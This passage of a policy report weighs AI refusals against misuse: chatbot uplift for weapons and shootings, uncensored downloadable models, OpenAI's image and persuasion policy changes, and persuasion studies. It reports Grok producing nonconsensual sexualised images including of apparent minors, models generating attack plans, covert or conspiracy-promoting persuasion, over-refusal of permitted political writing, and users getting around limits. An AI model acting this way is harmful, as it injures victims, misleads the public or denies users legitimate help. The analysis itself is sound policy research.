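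Even a large uplift would not increase attacks by the same proportion, because few people want to start an epidemic. The trials cannot measure how many do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters predicted that the likelihood of people causing an outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Even a doubling would be serious, but this is a guess by people who had overestimated how many participants would finish the original trial.

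### Attacks in which a suspect used a chatbot

Shootings require much less knowledge than biological weapons, and the evidence about them includes real attacks. Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, ABC News reported. The Canadian case is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Months earlier, OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT as possibly linked to violence, and the company had banned the account but had not alerted the police, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

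These cases show that suspects used chatbots, but not that chatbots contributed to the attacks. To show that information from a chatbot contributed, investigators would need to find an answer that the attacker acted on and could not easily have found elsewhere. The second condition is hard to prove because nobody can rerun an attack with a search engine in place of the chatbot. Many people carried out mass shootings before chatbots existed, so a lack of information is probably not what usually stops would-be shooters. A chatbot could also contribute by encouraging someone or treating the plan as normal, which an experiment that counts correct answers would miss.

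In the Canadian case, the most obvious failure was in how OpenAI responded after its monitoring picked up the danger, rather than in the model's refusals. The company banned the user, who remained free to find other tools. Calling the police might have made more difference than a stricter model, which might have changed nothing. But OpenAI's staff did not know which of the many people who write about violence would commit it, and reporting all of them would expose novelists and troubled teenagers to police visits.

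OpenAI has since tightened both safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced new limits, starting within weeks, on what ChatGPT will tell people about violence and weapons, and said the chatbot would be able to end conversations that fixate on violence. It also reports that OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. In February 2025 the company had told its models to assume good intentions in ambiguous cases, so the new limits are at least a partial retreat. They show that OpenAI now accepts some additional over-refusal to reduce the risk, but not that the earlier policy caused an attack. The referral figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of those people were dangerous.

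Attackers who use a chatbot can also fail. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, according to ABC News. They may have failed because of the safeguards or because missiles are very hard to build.

### Models without refusals

ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that their companies control. Other developers publish models that anyone can download, and people can modify these so they no longer refuse. The developer then cannot filter the conversations, monitor them or ban the user. Opponents of strict refusals argue that a serious attacker will switch to such a model, so the restrictions will mostly affect honest users. Strict refusals could also drive dangerous people away from services that might have reported them.

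Some developers already use similar reasoning to judge their own releases. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developers tested how much risk it would add. They gave ten people access to Beam and ten others access to Kimi K3, a rival model, and asked them all to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group working with the internet alone, so both models might have helped a great deal, or neither. It also could not reliably rank the two models, because it had only 20 participants and one extreme result.

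Comparing a new model with the most helpful rival has another drawback. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little, while the help available from all of them together keeps growing. Zvi Mowshowitz proposes comparing an answer with a world in which every AI refuses. This avoids the problem, but a company would have to withhold help that its users can easily get from a competitor.

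Advocates of refusals can reply that people planning violence do not seem to choose their tools carefully. The Tumbler Ridge suspect used ChatGPT, and even the would-be missile builders in Yemen used a commercial model with safeguards. Finding and running a modified model also takes some effort, which may deter an impulsive person. This argument is good for the teenagers in *Killer Apps* but weaker for a patient group with technical skills. The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies can report only people who use their services, not someone running a modified model at home.

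The other reply is to regulate downloadable models too. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the GAO tests, wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards and require companies to report illegal activity to the police, according to Raw Story. She is in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and plans at least one hearing on AI safety in early 2027. For a downloadable model, adequate safeguards would have to keep working after users modify it, which is a much harder standard to meet than refusing requests. Such a law also could not recall the copies people already have.

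## Deepfakes, harassment and manipulation

Refusals matter more for sexualised deepfakes than for weapons recipes. Someone who gets a nerve agent recipe from a chatbot still needs materials, skill and time to work unnoticed, whereas a malicious user who gets a sexualised deepfake of a classmate only has to share it. Megan Cutter, who heads victim services at RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, describes the result as "deep emotional harm, compounding betrayal with shame and exposure" in RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. The image can do this even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Refusals probably matter less for political manipulation, because a misleading essay does little damage until many people have read it and changed their minds.

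### OpenAI's image rules of March 2025

When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, it also relaxed its rules on images. With its earlier DALL·E models, the company had tried to block all images of public figures. The new generator would depict adult public figures unless they opted out, which OpenAI thought would help with satire, history, education and political speech. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could also generate hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, as long as the image did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. The company also became more permissive about borderline cases, such as pictures that could be either bullying or a joke at the user's own expense.

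OpenAI kept its bans on erotic images, extremist propaganda and instructions for weapons, and said it had "heightened safeguards" against sexual deepfakes. It also blocked photorealistic images of public figures under 18 and edits to uploaded photographs of children. ChatGPT would still refuse to imitate the style of a living artist.

In the blog post *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the company's shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. Jang argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create. In Jang's view, they tend to compare everyday pleasures such as memes with hypothetical worst cases, and rarely notice the good that a restriction prevents. Earlier models had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or "more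 Asian", which implied that being either was offensive. Jang expected some people to see the new policy as lowering safety standards, and thought this unfair to the team.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the change. He recalled that when OpenAI was the only company with models worth using, he felt it was pushing San Francisco's values on the whole world. A writer at BGR, a technology site, was more worried about how easily ChatGPT would now make deepfakes. The Decoder suggested competition as a possible motive, since xAI and others already restricted images less.

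The opt-out suits a senator with a press office better than a private person, who has no reason to use it until someone has uploaded their photograph. OpenAI also admitted that users might harass people in ways that "would only be apparent to the intended recipient". Any classifier would rate a picture of a woman's front door as harmless, but the picture could terrify her if it came from a former partner. A refusal policy could prevent this only by blocking pictures of doors in general.

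OpenAI's tests are an unusually direct measure of what refusals add. The company first ran the system with only its filters, which block prompts and finished images, and then also let the chat model refuse requests.

| Requests | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, with refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
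| Their requests for violent, abusive or hateful images | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Their requests for erotic images | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Scenarios resembling real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Against the outside testers, the model's refusals prevented about a third of the forbidden output that the filters missed, but more than doubled over-refusal. In the realistic scenarios, refusals made little difference to either measure. These figures support Jang's view that broad refusals are a blunt tool, at least when a company has good filters. They do not show that the new rules were safe, because OpenAI judged the output by those rules and would count a humiliating but permitted picture of a politician as a success.

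### Grok's "spicy" setting

xAI went much further in August 2025, when it launched Grok Imagine, a generator of images and short videos with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, soon reported that it had made nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift. A post quoted by Common Dreams said that users did not even have to ask for nudity, because selecting the setting was enough.

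Advocates warned about this feature months before the worst abuse. RAINN predicted in its headline that the setting would lead to sexual abuse. A coalition of consumer groups asked for an investigation in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The coalition also feared that xAI would train its models on the photographs people uploaded, making the models more likely to reproduce those people's likenesses. Another critic, quoted by Common Dreams, complained that xAI had ignored an earlier call to remove a sexual chatbot. These warnings identified the product, the setting and the kind of harm, so they were much more specific than the general fear that fewer refusals would lead to misuse.

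At the end of December, X users were replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them. Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* quotes one prompt, "put her into a very transparent mini-bikini". Another asked Grok to remove a school outfit. Grok replied publicly, so users didn't have to post the images separately.

For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images, or some 400, showed people who appeared to be under 18, including some who appeared to be under five. In a related sample of 50,000 posts, 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies to someone else's post.

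The sample shows proportions, not the total number of images, and leaves out anything people made privately. "Minimal attire" could include a swimwear advert or a user's own holiday photograph, and the 2% covers all images of apparent minors, sexualised or not. Even if only a tenth of the images of people in minimal attire were unwanted, that would be about 1 in every 19 images Grok posted, compared with 1 malicious request in 10,000 in the invented chemistry example. A rule against undressing people in other users' photographs would therefore turn away far more abusers for each legitimate user it inconvenienced than a refusal in the chemistry example would.

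Uplift also works differently here. People could already make such fakes with editing software or other AI tools, but that took some effort, and they then had to find an audience. Grok removed both obstacles. Much of this abuse was probably impulsive, so the argument that determined people will go elsewhere is weak here.

### What xAI and the regulators did

A post from Grok's account acknowledged "isolated cases" in which users had received images of minors in minimal clothing. It blamed "lapses in safeguards" and said the team was urgently fixing them, according to *xAI admits that Grok generated images of minors in minimal clothing*. Parsa Tajik, a member of xAI's technical staff, also said the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Musk had posted laughing emojis at pictures of famous people, including himself, in bikinis. He then warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content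 would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

This was X's main defence, and it resembles OpenAI's view that some misuse is the user's responsibility. The defence makes sense when a model cannot tell good requests from bad ones, but a request to undress a stranger is usually easy to recognise. Punishing the user afterwards does not undo the humiliation, and some images may be degrading without being illegal.

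X then limited image generation to "verified users". The advocacy group UltraViolet objected that paying customers could still make sexualised images of real people, and cited reports that others could easily get around the limit. Requiring a paid account might deter some people who fear being identified, but it does not make the model refuse any requests. Months later, in June 2026, WIRED found that Grok's site still hosted explicit deepfakes of famous women, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* recounts. xAI removed the images WIRED had found.

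Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

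In the United States, a group of attorneys general told X to delete the images, act against the users who had made illegal ones, and let people decide whether Grok could edit their content. A press release, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*, accuses X of having "encouraged and profited from" the deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It also gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. That deadline fell months after the surge, and a removal system helps only after an image is online.

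This case supports the advocates better than any other case of misuse. They warned of the danger in advance, a company marketed permissiveness as a feature, and the output was itself the harm. But the case supports only a narrow refusal. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had allowed political satire and pictures of celebrities while keeping its ban on sexual deepfakes, so a company can relax many of its image rules and still refuse to make sexual deepfakes.

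### OpenAI's change on persuasion

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework's list of dangerous capabilities to test before releasing a model. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company said it would rely on the Model Spec's ban on manipulating political views, its rules against using ChatGPT for campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations, which are organised, often covert attempts to sway the public.

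This change removed a test of how persuasive the models are but left the refusals in place. It could still weaken the refusals over time, because a company that does not measure persuasiveness may not notice when it needs stronger safeguards.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the update for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were growing more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other think tanks, said the change ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies demoting a risk just as their models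 approached it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more cautious and said it remained to be seen how the new approach would work in politics.

A safety researcher at another organisation, whom Fortune did not name, thought it reasonable for OpenAI to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because it is more ambiguous than a weapons attack and hard to evaluate before release. The researcher was right about the ambiguity, since health campaigns and fraudsters both use persuasion, but the difficulty of evaluating it is a less convincing reason now than it was then.

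### How persuasive the models are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had discussed a non-political topic with a chatbot.

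| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on full pay and could win up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

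Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's writing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

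The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

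In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to daily use than a conversation people are paid to have. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

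Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. This argument is convincing when a company secretly slants its own chatbot on one issue, although a shift of even 1 point could matter if the chatbot reached most voters before a close referendum. It is less useful for judging the effect of a campaign that uses AI to write to people, or of a trusted chatbot on someone who returns every day to ask for its opinion.

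Evidence from real campaigns is weaker, but it also suggests that attention is the main obstacle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they texted. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three people per thousand contacted. Tadepalli also notes that Republican groups did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads and lost badly. That result is weak evidence about persuasion, because they might have lost by more without the ads, and ads don't test persuasion through conversation.

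Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving would be useful to a campaign, but much of the expense of reaching people would remain.

### Whether refusals could stop manipulation

A chatbot can receive the same request for a letter about rent control from a tenant writing to the local paper and from the operator of 500 fake accounts. Under the February 2025 Model Spec, models should help with one-sided arguments. Refusing them would deny help to students, speechwriters and charities as well as propagandists, and would add to the over-refusal of political speech that the Oversight Board measured.

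Models sometimes decline this kind of work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes checking a model's opening messages for refusals while preparing an experiment on disclosure. One message read "I can't help campaign for a particular tax policy" and went on to compare different approaches to tax. A user could probably get around this by asking for the best arguments in favour of the policy, which is a normal request.

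A permissive model is not necessarily more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In *Killer Apps*, Claude had been the strictest of the major chatbots about violence, so strictness about violence evidently does not make a model less persuasive about politics.

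Refusals are more promising when the message is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Several models could increase belief as well as reduce it, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Telling a model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting them. That instruction may not work as well in ordinary politics, because few true facts support a conspiracy theory, while a propagandist in a debate about tax can choose from plenty on either side.

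For persuasion that looks like ordinary writing help, account monitoring is a better safeguard than refusal. A single letter about rent control gives no sign of misuse, but monitoring can flag an account that requests thousands of them in different people's voices. Disclosure can also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people were less persuaded when a notice before the chat revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its instructions. A law could require honest campaigns to show such a notice, but the operator of the 500 fake accounts would leave it out, and could avoid monitoring by running a downloaded model.
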